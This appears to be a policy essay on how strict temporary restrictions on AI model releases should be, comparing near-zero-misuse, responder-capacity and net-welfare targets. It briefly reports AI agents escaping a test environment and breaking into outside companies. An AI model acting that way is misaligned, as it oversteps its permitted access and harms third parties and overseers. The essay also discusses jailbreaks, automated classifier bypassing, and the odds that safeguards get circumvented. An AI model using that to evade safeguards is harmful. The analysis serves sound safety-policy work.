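# How strict temporary limits on AI releases should be, and what should set the target

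## What a temporary release restriction is and what can be made stricter

A temporary release restriction is a limit, intended to be lifted later, on who may use an AI model or which of its abilities they may use. AI companies usually impose these limits on their own models, though governments occasionally impose them. The usual worry is that a model with useful abilities can also do harm. For example, a model that finds security flaws in software helps both the people who fix the flaws and the people who exploit them, and holding it back gives the people fixing them some time. *Too Dangerous to Deploy* (Just Security, 2026) recounts that in April 2026 the AI company Anthropic kept its Mythos Preview model from the public for this reason and gave it to about 50 partner organisations.

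The restrictions are meant to prevent misuse, which Anderljung and Hazell define in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes". This excludes accidents and incompetence. Almost no restriction stops all misuse, and the misuse that still happens while a restriction is in force is called residual misuse. Restrictions also stop legitimate work, and Anderljung and Hazell warn that limiting an AI's abilities can reduce legitimate use more than misuse.

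### Bans, pauses and the adaptation buffer

A permanent ban has no end date and no condition that would end it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner accepts short delays but rejects indefinite ones. She explains that training the world's best model costs more every year, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls fast once somebody has reached it. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. A ban on AI that can help a novice hack a power grid would therefore have to cover more people and smaller computers each year, while becoming less effective.

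Her alternative is to make good use of what she named the adaptation buffer: the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous ability and its wide availability. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can repair systems, stockpile equipment or train staff. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a paper from the year before, had already urged more work on adapting society as a complement to changing what AI systems can do. Toner's essay added the idea of a limited window and two ways to lengthen it. One is to delay wide availability, as a release restriction tries to do. The other is to see the ability coming sooner, for instance by running trials of how much a model helps people make biological weapons, so that preparation starts earlier.

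The buffer and the restriction can differ in length. A company may hold a model back for a year, but a substitute, meaning another model or method with roughly the same ability, may reach everyone after eight months. The last four months of the restriction would then add little to the buffer. Eight months is about how far freely downloadable models have trailed the leading ones, according to *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026).

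A pause in development acts earlier than a release restriction, which applies to a finished model and may let its maker keep using it and train the next one. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) uses "pacing" for controlling when developers build AIs above a stated level of ability, including models that never leave the company. Two events in July 2026 concerned development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had paused its own training after its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week after OpenAI disclosed that incident, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow development if that became necessary, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI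 workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Under one AI Futures Project proposal, companies could do their own AI research only with models that had finished training some nine months earlier. The public would probably get each model before its maker could use it for that research, which reverses the order under a release restriction.

A restriction can permanently limit access to one model but only temporarily limit access to its abilities. Anthropic said it had no plan to make Mythos Preview itself generally available, but that it hoped to release models of the same class once it had better safeguards. Attackers and defenders care about the abilities, so it makes sense to count such a restriction as temporary.

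### Where the model runs

Most ways of tightening or loosening a restriction depend on hosted access, which means the developer keeps the model on its own servers. Users reach the model through a website or an API, which lets their programs send it requests. The developer can see each request and cut a user off.

The alternative is to publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranges releases on six levels from fully closed to fully open, and finds that downloadable models serve outside researchers better but make misuse hard to track and safety controls easy to remove. Anderljung and Hazell note that users could disable the safety filter in early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting a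 few lines of code. Default safeguards may still deter casual abusers. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, includes this effect in a mathematical model of release but assumes that skilled attackers remove the safeguards.

Nobody can recall published weights, so a developer that releases them cannot make this setting stricter again. Weights can also become public without the developer deciding to release them. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, planned to offer a hosted version first and the weights later, but somebody leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted release.

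### The dials

A restriction is stricter the more people it excludes, the more abilities it blocks and the longer it lasts. *Deployment Corrections* (2023) describes the tools a developer can use to restrict a hosted model: lists of permitted or excluded users, caps on usage, limits on abilities, bans on particular applications and, at the strictest, shutdown. The paper is about models already on the market, but nearly all of these tools work just as well at launch, and a developer can combine them freely.

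The most visible restriction is on who gets access. A developer can exclude only the people on a blocklist or admit only those on an allowlist. Trusted access applies an allowlist to particular abilities, so that vetted users get what the developer blocks for everyone else. If they get a model before the public does, the interval is called a defender-first window. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* (Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, 2026) describes two schemes that differ in breadth. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, the programme for Mythos, took in major technology firms and maintainers of critical software, while OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber admitted a broader group that included independent security professionals. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed three grades: promote access, manage access, and deny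 by default, the strictest, which still gives selected defenders the model.

To block an ability, a developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, remove tools such as web browsing, or forbid fine-tuning, which is further training by the user. It can also add a classifier, a small AI system that detects and blocks harmful requests or answers. None of these measures blocks an ability completely. Users can bypass safeguards with prompts called jailbreaks, and training a model to refuse steers it away from dangerous answers without removing the underlying knowledge. Classifiers can also cause false refusals, in which a safeguard blocks a legitimate request. For example, when Anderljung and Hazell asked OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat, it refused on grounds of content policy.

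A developer can separately choose what happens after a classifier flags a request. At its launch in 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 passed flagged requests to a weaker model rather than simply refusing them, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). Users lose less this way because they still get an answer, though a weaker one.

Caps on use matter for automated agents, which are programs that call a model repeatedly to carry out a long task. *Deployment Corrections* describes a hypothetical case in which a company raises its hourly limit on prompts. Agents that used to hit the limit a few minutes into each hour become practical, and some people use them for sabotage and to steal trade secrets. The company restores the old cap for everyone except safety-critical customers such as emergency services, then lifts it again several months later. While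 the cap is in place, the model keeps all its abilities, but running these agents is impractical for most customers.

Closer monitoring does not directly withhold anything from honest users, but it reduces their privacy, since the provider sees prompts that may contain confidential code or patient records. Identity checks will also keep some people away. Monitoring also requires staff, whose reviewer capacity is the number of models, access applications or reports they can check per week. When a trusted-access scheme receives more applications than its reviewers can handle, a long queue makes it stricter in practice than its written rules.

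The last thing that can be adjusted is how long a restriction lasts. A lifting condition is the stated fact or date that ends or loosens a restriction. Some restrictions are short. The US government restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026 and lifted the limits at the end of the month, according to a Lawfare summary in July.

### Two restrictions of equal length

The length of a restriction is the easiest of these settings to report, but it is a poor indicator of the others. In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a company has built a hosted model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A million people would use it for all sorts of work. The company is choosing between two restrictions.

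| Dial | Restriction A | Restriction B |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | 1,000 staff at 50 chosen organisations | All 1,000,000 users |
| Which abilities | Everything for the chosen staff, nothing for others | Everything except writing attack code; 15,000 vetted security workers get that too |
| Amount of use | No cap | A cap that only automated programs reach |
| Monitoring | Partners report on their own use | Classifiers read every request |
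| Weights | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Length | 180 days | 180 days |

Restriction A takes the whole model away from 999,000 people for 180 days, or about 180 million user-days. Restriction B takes away one ability, writing attack code, from 985,000 people. If that would have made up 2% of their use, the loss over the same 180 days is about 3.5 million user-days, roughly a fiftieth as much. Even if B lasted two years, it would withhold less than a tenth of what A withholds in six months.

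The count is crude because it treats every request as equally valuable, while the blocked 2% might include most of the danger and some of the best defensive work. It also assumes a perfect classifier. For each 1% of harmless requests that the classifier blocks by mistake, B loses another 1.8 million user-days. The gap is wide enough that a fair amount of such error would not close it.

### GPT-2 in 2019

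The first well-known restriction of this type limited the size of the model released. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, and withheld the full model for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called the decision an experiment and said the company was not sure it was right. OpenAI released a version with 124 million parameters immediately, followed by versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model in November. In the meantime four outside research groups studied misuse, detection and bias (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, 2019).

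OpenAI used the nine months to gather evidence at each step. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million version scored 6.07, the next 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small difference between the last two made OpenAI more inclined to publish the full model. Another partner showed that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. Meanwhile, a group of students published a similar model, and by November others had released larger ones. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, partly to give the field a complete test case, and reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

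The term "staged release" has since broadened. For a hosted model, it can mean starting with few users, with a weaker version, or without fine-tuning, as the online essay *Staged release* points out.

It is hard to say whether OpenAI was too cautious in 2019. In May it listed the factors it was weighing, including how easy each version was to use, how soon others would replicate it, and how much demand there was for beneficial uses. But it never said how much misuse would have led it to withhold the full model, or how much lost benefit would have led it to release the model sooner. The clean record on misuse could mean either that the restriction worked or that it was unnecessary.

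### Three targets

A target level was missing. This is the amount of misuse, load or net cost that a restriction's authors aim for. Those three measures are the main candidates, and each has its own unit.

- Hold misuse near zero, measured in successful misuses. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment gives a version for weapons of mass destruction: developers should deploy a model able to advise on them only where a determined actor "would reliably fail" to get the advice.
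- Keep harm within responder capacity, measured in cases per week, where responder capacity is the number of cases that the people who repair, investigate or treat harm can handle in that time. Ee and Kraprayoon compare the danger to Covid-19, which overwhelmed hospitals because patients arrived faster than the hospitals could absorb them.
- Choose the setting with the greatest net welfare, meaning benefits minus harms in some common measure such as money, with the benefits that a delay postpones counted as well. Commey ranks release policies this way.

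The choice of target can change the verdict on a restriction even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose restriction B lets through 12 successful attacks a week. Without its classifier there would be 30, and legitimate users would gain work worth $5 million a week. Responders can handle 40 attacks a week. Someone who wants misuse near zero will call B too loose. Someone who only wants attacks to stay within responders' capacity will call it too strict, since responders could handle all 30. Someone who wants to maximize net welfare will keep the classifier only if the 18 attacks it prevents each week would do more than about $278,000 of damage each, because the total would then exceed the $5 million that users lose.

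Critics of B could therefore agree on every number and still disagree about whether to make it stricter or looser. Until B has a stated target, they have no standard for calling it "too strict" or "too loose". In the parallel debate on pacing development, AI Futures Project offers, as an example, a limit of roughly 1% risk of irreversible AI takeover per company per month, and compares it with the US aviation regulator's limit of a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight. Many people will find 1% far too high, but because the target is a number, they can say how much lower it should be.

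## The case for holding misuse near zero

The argument for a near-zero target starts from how much harm a single successful misuse can do. When an attacker uses an AI model to break into a company's network, the company can usually restore its systems, and the software's maintainers can fix the flaw. But nobody can recall a contagious pathogen once someone has used a model to make and release it, and it could kill very many people before doctors identify it. Even one such release in a decade would be a disaster, while a few break-ins a week may be tolerable.

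OpenAI applies a similar test when it decides which abilities to track most closely. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves this tracking for abilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI took persuasion off the list in 2025 because it did not meet these criteria, and now handles it through usage rules and monitoring.

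Rare, very large harms also leave little room for trial and error. A developer can loosen a limit on ordinary hacking, count the attacks and tighten the limit again if there are too many. But if a limit left, say, a 2% chance of a very large attack each year, 98 years in 100 would pass without one, so a first year without one would be almost no evidence that the limit was strict enough.

### Current limits on biology

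The leading developers already restrict help with biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) distinguishes two dangers. One is a model that significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. The other is a model that can replace one of the few hundred specialists able to develop a new weapon, with consequences at least as bad as those of Covid-19. Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model had reached the level for known weapons but not for new ones. It found this harder to judge than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

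Anthropic's protections include classifiers that block dangerous biology requests, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks, and security against theft of the model weights. OpenAI also relies on vetting. In June 2025, its head of safety systems expected some successors to its o3 model to reach the company's "high" risk level for biology, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). At that level, a model can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat.

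OpenAI runs two trusted-access schemes for biology. One covers GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research that has been open only to vetted organisations since its launch in April 2026. According to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), applicants must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit use to approved staff. The other scheme covers biology work on OpenAI's ordinary models. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable identity, a named person responsible for insider threats, and a report of any suspected misuse within 24 hours.

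OpenAI first offered GPT-Rosalind only in the United States. In September 2026 it opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide but kept the vetting. Developers may often loosen restrictions with a near-zero target this way, by admitting more vetted users but never opening access to everyone.

People do try to misuse AI models for biology. Anthropic (2026) listed biological misuse among the activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, somebody asked Claude, the company's model, to help make a virus more harmful, according to the broadcaster WDBO. We can't reliably estimate from such cases how many people try or how many could have succeeded.

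### Attempts and successes

The number of successes to expect depends on how many attempts people make and how likely each one is to get through:

expected successes = attempts × chance that each gets through

If people make 1,000 attempts and a safeguard stops 99% of them, about 10 will get through. For a near-zero target, the chance of at least one success matters more. If each try gets through with probability p, and the tries are independent, a user fails all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. So:

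chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For a user who makes 100 tries against a safeguard that stops 99%, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Share of tries stopped | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99.99% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 99.999% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |

If a safeguard becomes ten times better at stopping misuse but attackers try ten times as often, the same number of attempts succeed. Automation is making attempts easier. Anthropic built an automated system to find ways around its own biological-weapons classifiers and compared it with the best human entries in its reward programme. The system did at least as well in all 24 comparisons, and it took a day or two rather than the programme's weeks or months. Attackers could build similar tools, though the tools might work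 less well without inside knowledge.

### When tries are not independent

The 63% figure is based on every try having the same odds, whatever happened before. A user who repeats one blocked prompt 100 times will do little better than one who sends it once, while a user who learns from each refusal may do better than the formula predicts.

Monitoring can also limit the number of tries. If a developer bans an account after five blocked requests, the user's chance of success falls to about 5%. A user with 20 accounts gets 100 tries again, which raises the chance back to 63%. OpenAI's possible tests of a safeguard therefore include how easily testers can create accounts without detection.

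A weapon project also needs many answers. Suppose an attacker needs ten different pieces of blocked advice and tries ten times for each. If a safeguard blocks 99% of tries and the tries are independent, the chance of getting a given piece is about 9.6%, and the chance of getting all ten is less than one in ten billion. But one jailbreak that works on every question removes nearly all of this protection. So it makes sense that Anthropic wants developers to show that their measures are hard to "reliably, sustainably circumvent", a stricter test than whether one bad answer ever slips out.

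A single fault can let every misuse attempt through. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging.

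Suppose a fault of this kind disables a safeguard completely on one day in 100, and the safeguard works perfectly on the other 99. On average it still stops 99% of attempts, and a user who makes 100 attempts on one random day has only a 1% chance of success. But when the safeguard is down, all attackers get through at the same time.

Anthropic later used another model to search the contractors' transcripts and flag those that were high risk. It flagged 1,197, and all but 62 came from the company's own teams or from safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, so serious attempts were probably very rare in this group. The finding is weaker evidence about the public, since an attacker who didn't know about the gap had no reason to seek it out. Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the contractors' employers.

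### A ceiling instead of zero

A target of literally zero misuse means that no attack can ever succeed. A risk ceiling instead limits the probability of a given harm over a given period. For example, a government might cap the chance of an AI-assisted attack killing a million people at 1 in 1,000 per year. AI Futures Project's example of a 1% monthly risk of AI takeover has the same form.

A ceiling makes it possible to work out how good a safeguard must be. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 people a year seek a model's help with such an attack, and that one in 100 of those who get it would go on to succeed. To keep the risk within a ceiling of 1 in 1,000 a year, no more than one in 2,000 of these people can get the help, because 200 × 1/2,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000. The safeguard must therefore stop 99.95% of them, however many times each person tries. If it stops only 99%, the yearly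 risk is about 2%, or 20 times the ceiling. If one in ten of those helped would succeed, the safeguard would have to stop 99.995%.

Nobody knows how many attackers there are or how likely they are to succeed, so an estimate like this could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung consider this problem in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which draws on practice in other industries. They distinguish risk thresholds, which limit risk itself, from capability thresholds, which name abilities that make a model too dangerous to release without safeguards. AI companies were using capability thresholds but apparently not risk thresholds.

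"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" considers risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to check. It advises companies to decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on those thresholds until risk estimates improve. That seems right for biology, where a company can test whether a model helps a novice in the laboratory but can't observe how many novices want to kill a million people.

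### How developers word their limits

OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases a model with high-risk abilities, but it attaches no number to that phrase. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leadership makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. AI Lab Watch objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework in August 2026.

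OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets Californian and European law. Under it, OpenAI will not deploy a model unless the remaining risk is within "acceptable levels", with a safety margin. The framework covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. These thresholds define which harms count, but do not limit how likely such an incident may be.

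Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk "below acceptable levels". The first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise in February 2026, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued.

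Anthropic now recommends that every developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using that developer's models. Anthropic promises to keep its own protections at least as strong as they are now. It also expects to meet the standard it recommends but does not guarantee it.

"Significantly" is as vague as "sufficiently". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that "very low", "low" and "medium" risk also lack strict definitions. After finding the gap in its classifiers, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". Without numbers, outsiders can't tell whether its estimate of the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

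Capability thresholds can shift as well. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers, but now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic believes its models may give relevant attackers significant help without meeting the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger more precisely, but a stated risk ceiling would make it easier to judge whether the company had also become more willing to accept risk.

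### Objections

Critics of a near-zero target can point out that no safeguard is perfect. Anthropic itself says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness" against future attackers. Supporters can reply that safeguards work in layers. If two layers each stop 99% of attempts and fail independently, only one attempt in 10,000 gets past both. Vetting reduces the number of attempts, and attackers who get through still need materials and laboratory skill.

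This reply is good if the layers are independent. If one faulty setting disables both layers for 1% of traffic, about one try in 100 gets through, a hundred times the rate with independent layers. The fault at Anthropic disabled both the classifiers and the logs that might have revealed the problem. The company said that finding this fault made it more likely that there were similar ones it did not know about. For a developer with a near-zero target, looking for shared faults may be more useful than improving a classifier that already works well.

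Another objection is that zero misuse would mean never releasing a model. This is correct, so the target can't be taken literally. Even withholding a model does not bring the risk to zero. In spring 2026 a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to Mythos Preview, which the company was withholding from the public, without any blocking by biology classifiers.

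A ceiling allows release once the risk is low enough, but a very low ceiling can still amount to a ban because nobody can prove that a model meets it. To be 95% confident that a safeguard fails less than once in 2,000 attempts, testers would need about 6,000 independent attempts without a failure. If each attempt has to represent weeks of effort by a determined attacker, no company can run that many. A workable ceiling therefore has to rest partly on arguments about attackers' skills and physical obstacles, and reviewers have to be willing to accept such arguments.

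The hardest objection to answer is that withholding also does harm. People who develop vaccines or detect outbreaks need some of the same knowledge as people who make weapons. OpenAI admits in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work. Its *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls for evaluations that cover "both sides of the ledger", meaning extra misuse as well as better defence.

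Trusted access partly answers this objection, but it doesn't help a small laboratory that can't meet the governance requirements. A near-zero rule could also, in principle, lead to more deaths. Suppose a stricter limit cut the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. That would save 900 lives a year on average. If the limit also delayed treatments that would have saved 2,000 people a year, it would do more harm than good. Supporters can answer that a pandemic might kill far more than a million people. That is a serious point about the size of the harm, but a rule based only on misuse provides no way to weigh that harm against the delayed treatments.

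### Which harms justify a near-zero target

The argument is strongest for contagious pathogens that could start a pandemic, because one release could do enormous harm and responders might not be able to contain it. AI Lab Watch considers biological misuse of hosted models relatively low-stakes, on the grounds that small-scale misuse will probably come first and the developer will notice it and withdraw the model. This reasoning is persuasive for criminals who attack repeatedly, but much less so for someone planning a single release, who has no need to commit a smaller attack first. Developers also don't always notice misuse, as Anthropic's missing logs show.

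Chemical weapons can kill many people, but they do not spread from person to person, so the harm from each attack has a limit. OpenAI similarly puts biology first because biological threats could be more severe. A strict ceiling still makes sense for chemical attacks that could kill thousands. One successful nuclear attack would clearly be too many, but attackers also need fissile material and specialised equipment, which already keeps the risk down. Restricting an AI model would therefore probably reduce that risk by less.

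Most cyber misuse does not justify a near-zero target, because victims can usually recover from fraud, data theft and ordinary break-ins, even if at great cost. The exception is an attack that could do very large or irreversible damage, for example to military or industrial systems. OpenAI has a "critical" level for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that OpenAI's Astra model, then unreleased, might meet that level. A developer could set a near-zero target for attacks on military or industrial systems and a looser one for the model's other security work.

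## The case for keeping harm within what responders and reviewers can handle

Recovering from a break-in takes skilled people, and when they are all busy, the attacker stays in the network longer and other attackers have more time to use the same flaw. Supporters of a capacity target see this overload as the main danger and would accept misuse up to the level that responders and reviewers can handle.

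The argument holds only if the harm per case rises once responders are overloaded. If each break-in did the same damage regardless of how many others were happening, responder capacity would be an arbitrary place to put the limit.

### The pandemic comparison

Ee and Kraprayoon compare software developers to the hospitals overwhelmed by Covid-19. The fear, which some people call the "vulnpocalypse", is that AI models will find flaws faster than developers can sort the reports, test fixes and distribute them. In this comparison, restricting a model works like a quarantine. The same flaws may all be found eventually, but developers have more time to deal with them.

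A quarantine only helps if people use the time to improve their defences. During the pandemic, the US government's Operation Warp Speed sped up the development and manufacture of vaccines, and Ee and Kraprayoon want an equivalent for cyber defence. Governments would choose which defenders to help first, such as power and water companies, then pay for AI models to be turned into tools those defenders can use and for engineers to install them.

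Ee and Kraprayoon also cite China, which stamped out the virus within its borders after its first lockdowns. People then travelled freely inside the country for two years. But Chinese vaccines were weaker than the Western mRNA vaccines, and many vulnerable elderly people had not taken them. When the "zero Covid" policy ended, a devastating wave of deaths followed. A low number of attacks during a restriction is therefore weak evidence that it is safe to lift. If hospitals and utilities have no better tools and no more staff than when the restriction began, they will be overloaded when it ends, or sooner if a substitute for the restricted AI appears.

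The comparison is imperfect because a report of a software flaw, unlike an infection, is useful even when it arrives at a bad time. Much of the load on software developers comes from well-meaning people, some of whom have vetted access. According to Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, Anthropic's Project Glasswing reported 530 serious flaws to open-source projects in roughly a month, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down. The public had no access to the model at the time. A capacity target may therefore require limits on how fast defenders send reports, which a target based only on misuse would not.

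A temporary limit can prevent overload only if the surge is also temporary. If the long-run flow of cases is more than responders can handle, the limit only postpones the overload. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) predicts that the number of flaws found will keep rising as AI improves, then fall as it runs out of flaws to find, though he doesn't know how high the peak will be or how long it will last. In the mathematical model in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026), however, new reports never stop, because programmers keep introducing flaws through new code and updates. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) analysed public records and found no sign so far that old flaws are running out.

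### A simple queue

Queueing theory can help work out how close to capacity the target can safely be. If more cases arrive each week than a team can handle, the backlog grows by the difference. A team that can handle 100 cases a week but receives 120 falls behind by 20 a week, and after a year it has more than 1,000 cases waiting.

Cases also have to wait when the team has capacity to spare, because they arrive irregularly and some take longer than others. In the simplest model, a single team handles one case at a time, and both arrivals and handling times are random. As long as a is below c, the average time between a case's arrival and its completion is:

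average time in weeks = 1/(c − a)

For a team that works around the clock and can handle 100 cases a week, this gives:

| Arrivals per week | Average time per case | Average number of open cases |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 weeks (about 8 hours) | 4 |
| 95 | 0.2 weeks (about 34 hours) | 19 |
| 99 | 1 week | 99 |

Going from 80 to 99 arrivals is an increase of about 24%, but the average case then takes 20 times as long. A target of 99 would be within capacity, but a small forecasting error would push the team over the limit.

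Surges are another reason to stay well below capacity. If a team can handle 100 cases a week and 300 arrive each week for ten weeks, the backlog reaches 2,000, and a case reported then waits about 20 weeks. Once arrivals drop back to 80 a week, the team can work off only 20 old cases a week, so clearing the backlog takes 100 weeks. With 95 arrivals a week, it would take nearly eight years.

The right target therefore depends on how quickly the team needs to recover. A team that can handle c cases a week can clear S extra cases within T weeks only if normal arrivals are at most c − S/T a week. With a capacity of 100 cases a week, for instance, clearing 2,000 extra cases in 40 weeks means keeping normal arrivals at or below 50 a week, or half of capacity.

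A developer can then work out how strict a restriction has to be. Suppose 40 cases a week would arrive anyway and an unrestricted release would add 60. To keep the total at 50, the restriction must prevent 50 of the 60 extra cases, or about 83%. That is far below the 99.95% in the earlier example of attacks that could kill a million people.

Real queues are usually worse than this simple one. Using records from open-source software and a logistics company, *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal, 2026) found that cases arrive in bursts and that some repairs take extremely long. Both lengthen the wait for other cases.

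Stucke (2026), in *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem*, calculated how long critical issues would take if Apache, a large family of open-source projects, reserved part of its repair capacity for them. If the reserved capacity were busy 50% of the time, the average would be 47 days, rising to 138 days at 70% and 640 days at 90%. With the same average repair time, a simple formula gives only about 16, 38 and 147 days. The extra delay comes from the few repairs that take very long.

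Many repair queues are already at or over capacity. Stucke estimates that about 94% of the new issues in the Apache sample, and nearly all of those in a sample from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, went into queues where work arrived at least as fast as people completed it. These are issues of all kinds, not just security flaws. Limiting AI models could not by itself bring such a queue below capacity, because ordinary work already fills it. In two Apache projects that got back below capacity, the median time for critical issues fell from 47 to 15 days and from 277 to 71. These drops match what the theory predicts, though two projects are too few to establish a general rule.

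### Whose capacity runs out first

Most of the evidence of overload is about software maintainers, who look after software and fix its flaws. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, called its security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people kept finding the same flaws with the same AI tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). At OpenSSL, which provides encryption for much of the internet, security reports and enquiries rose from about nine a month to about 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. If each took a working day to assess, the workload would have grown from less than half of one person's month to more than three full-time jobs.

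Maintainers spend more time judging vulnerability reports than writing fixes. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data transfer tool with billions of installations. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, says that assessing each report takes hours to days, and that better reports take longer. Once he has confirmed a flaw, fixing it is usually quick. More accurate AI tools may therefore increase maintainers' work, because nobody can dismiss a detailed, plausible report at a glance.

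Overloaded maintainers sometimes stop accepting reports. Google stopped taking submissions to its reward programme for open-source flaws on 1 October 2026, after a sharp rise in invalid and irrelevant ones, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*. Such closures also shut out honest researchers who have found serious flaws. But not every repair process has slowed down. Lbath and colleagues found that the median time to a fix in one large disclosure programme stayed between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026.

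After maintainers publish a fix, operators have to install it. Luta Security, a consultancy, treats making patches and deploying them as separate bottlenecks. Hospitals and utilities run all day, and Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt think installing every patch would be disruptive for them and often unnecessary. Operators also have to test each patch, because a bad one can do a lot of damage. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world.

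The slowest stage determines how many flaws get repaired. If maintainers can fix 100 flaws a week and a hospital can install only 60 patches, hiring more maintainers will lengthen the hospital's queue. It might also increase the danger, because attackers can study a published patch to learn how to exploit machines that don't have it yet.

Incident responders deal with attacks that have already succeeded. In the United States, they include staff at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which the Trump administration has cut by a third, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The agency is now trying to rebuild, but about 250 prospective hires were still waiting for clearance in September 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

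A restriction can create work for reviewers, who act at an earlier stage than responders. OpenAI reviews each request for Trusted Access for Cyber before granting it, and may ask for evidence about the applicant's organisation and the defensive work it plans. If the company behind the hypothetical restriction B could check 500 applications a week, vetting the 15,000 security workers would take 30 weeks (210 days), longer than the 180 days the restriction was meant to last.

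Government testers may be the scarcest reviewers. The US testing centre, long known as CAISI, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored a bill to establish the centre in law, thinks it will need closer to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The centre had no permanent leader in November 2026 and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If a government required such a centre to test every leading model before release, and developers submitted 48 a year when it could test only 26, the queue would grow by 22 a year. Some models would then stay restricted only because they had not yet been tested.

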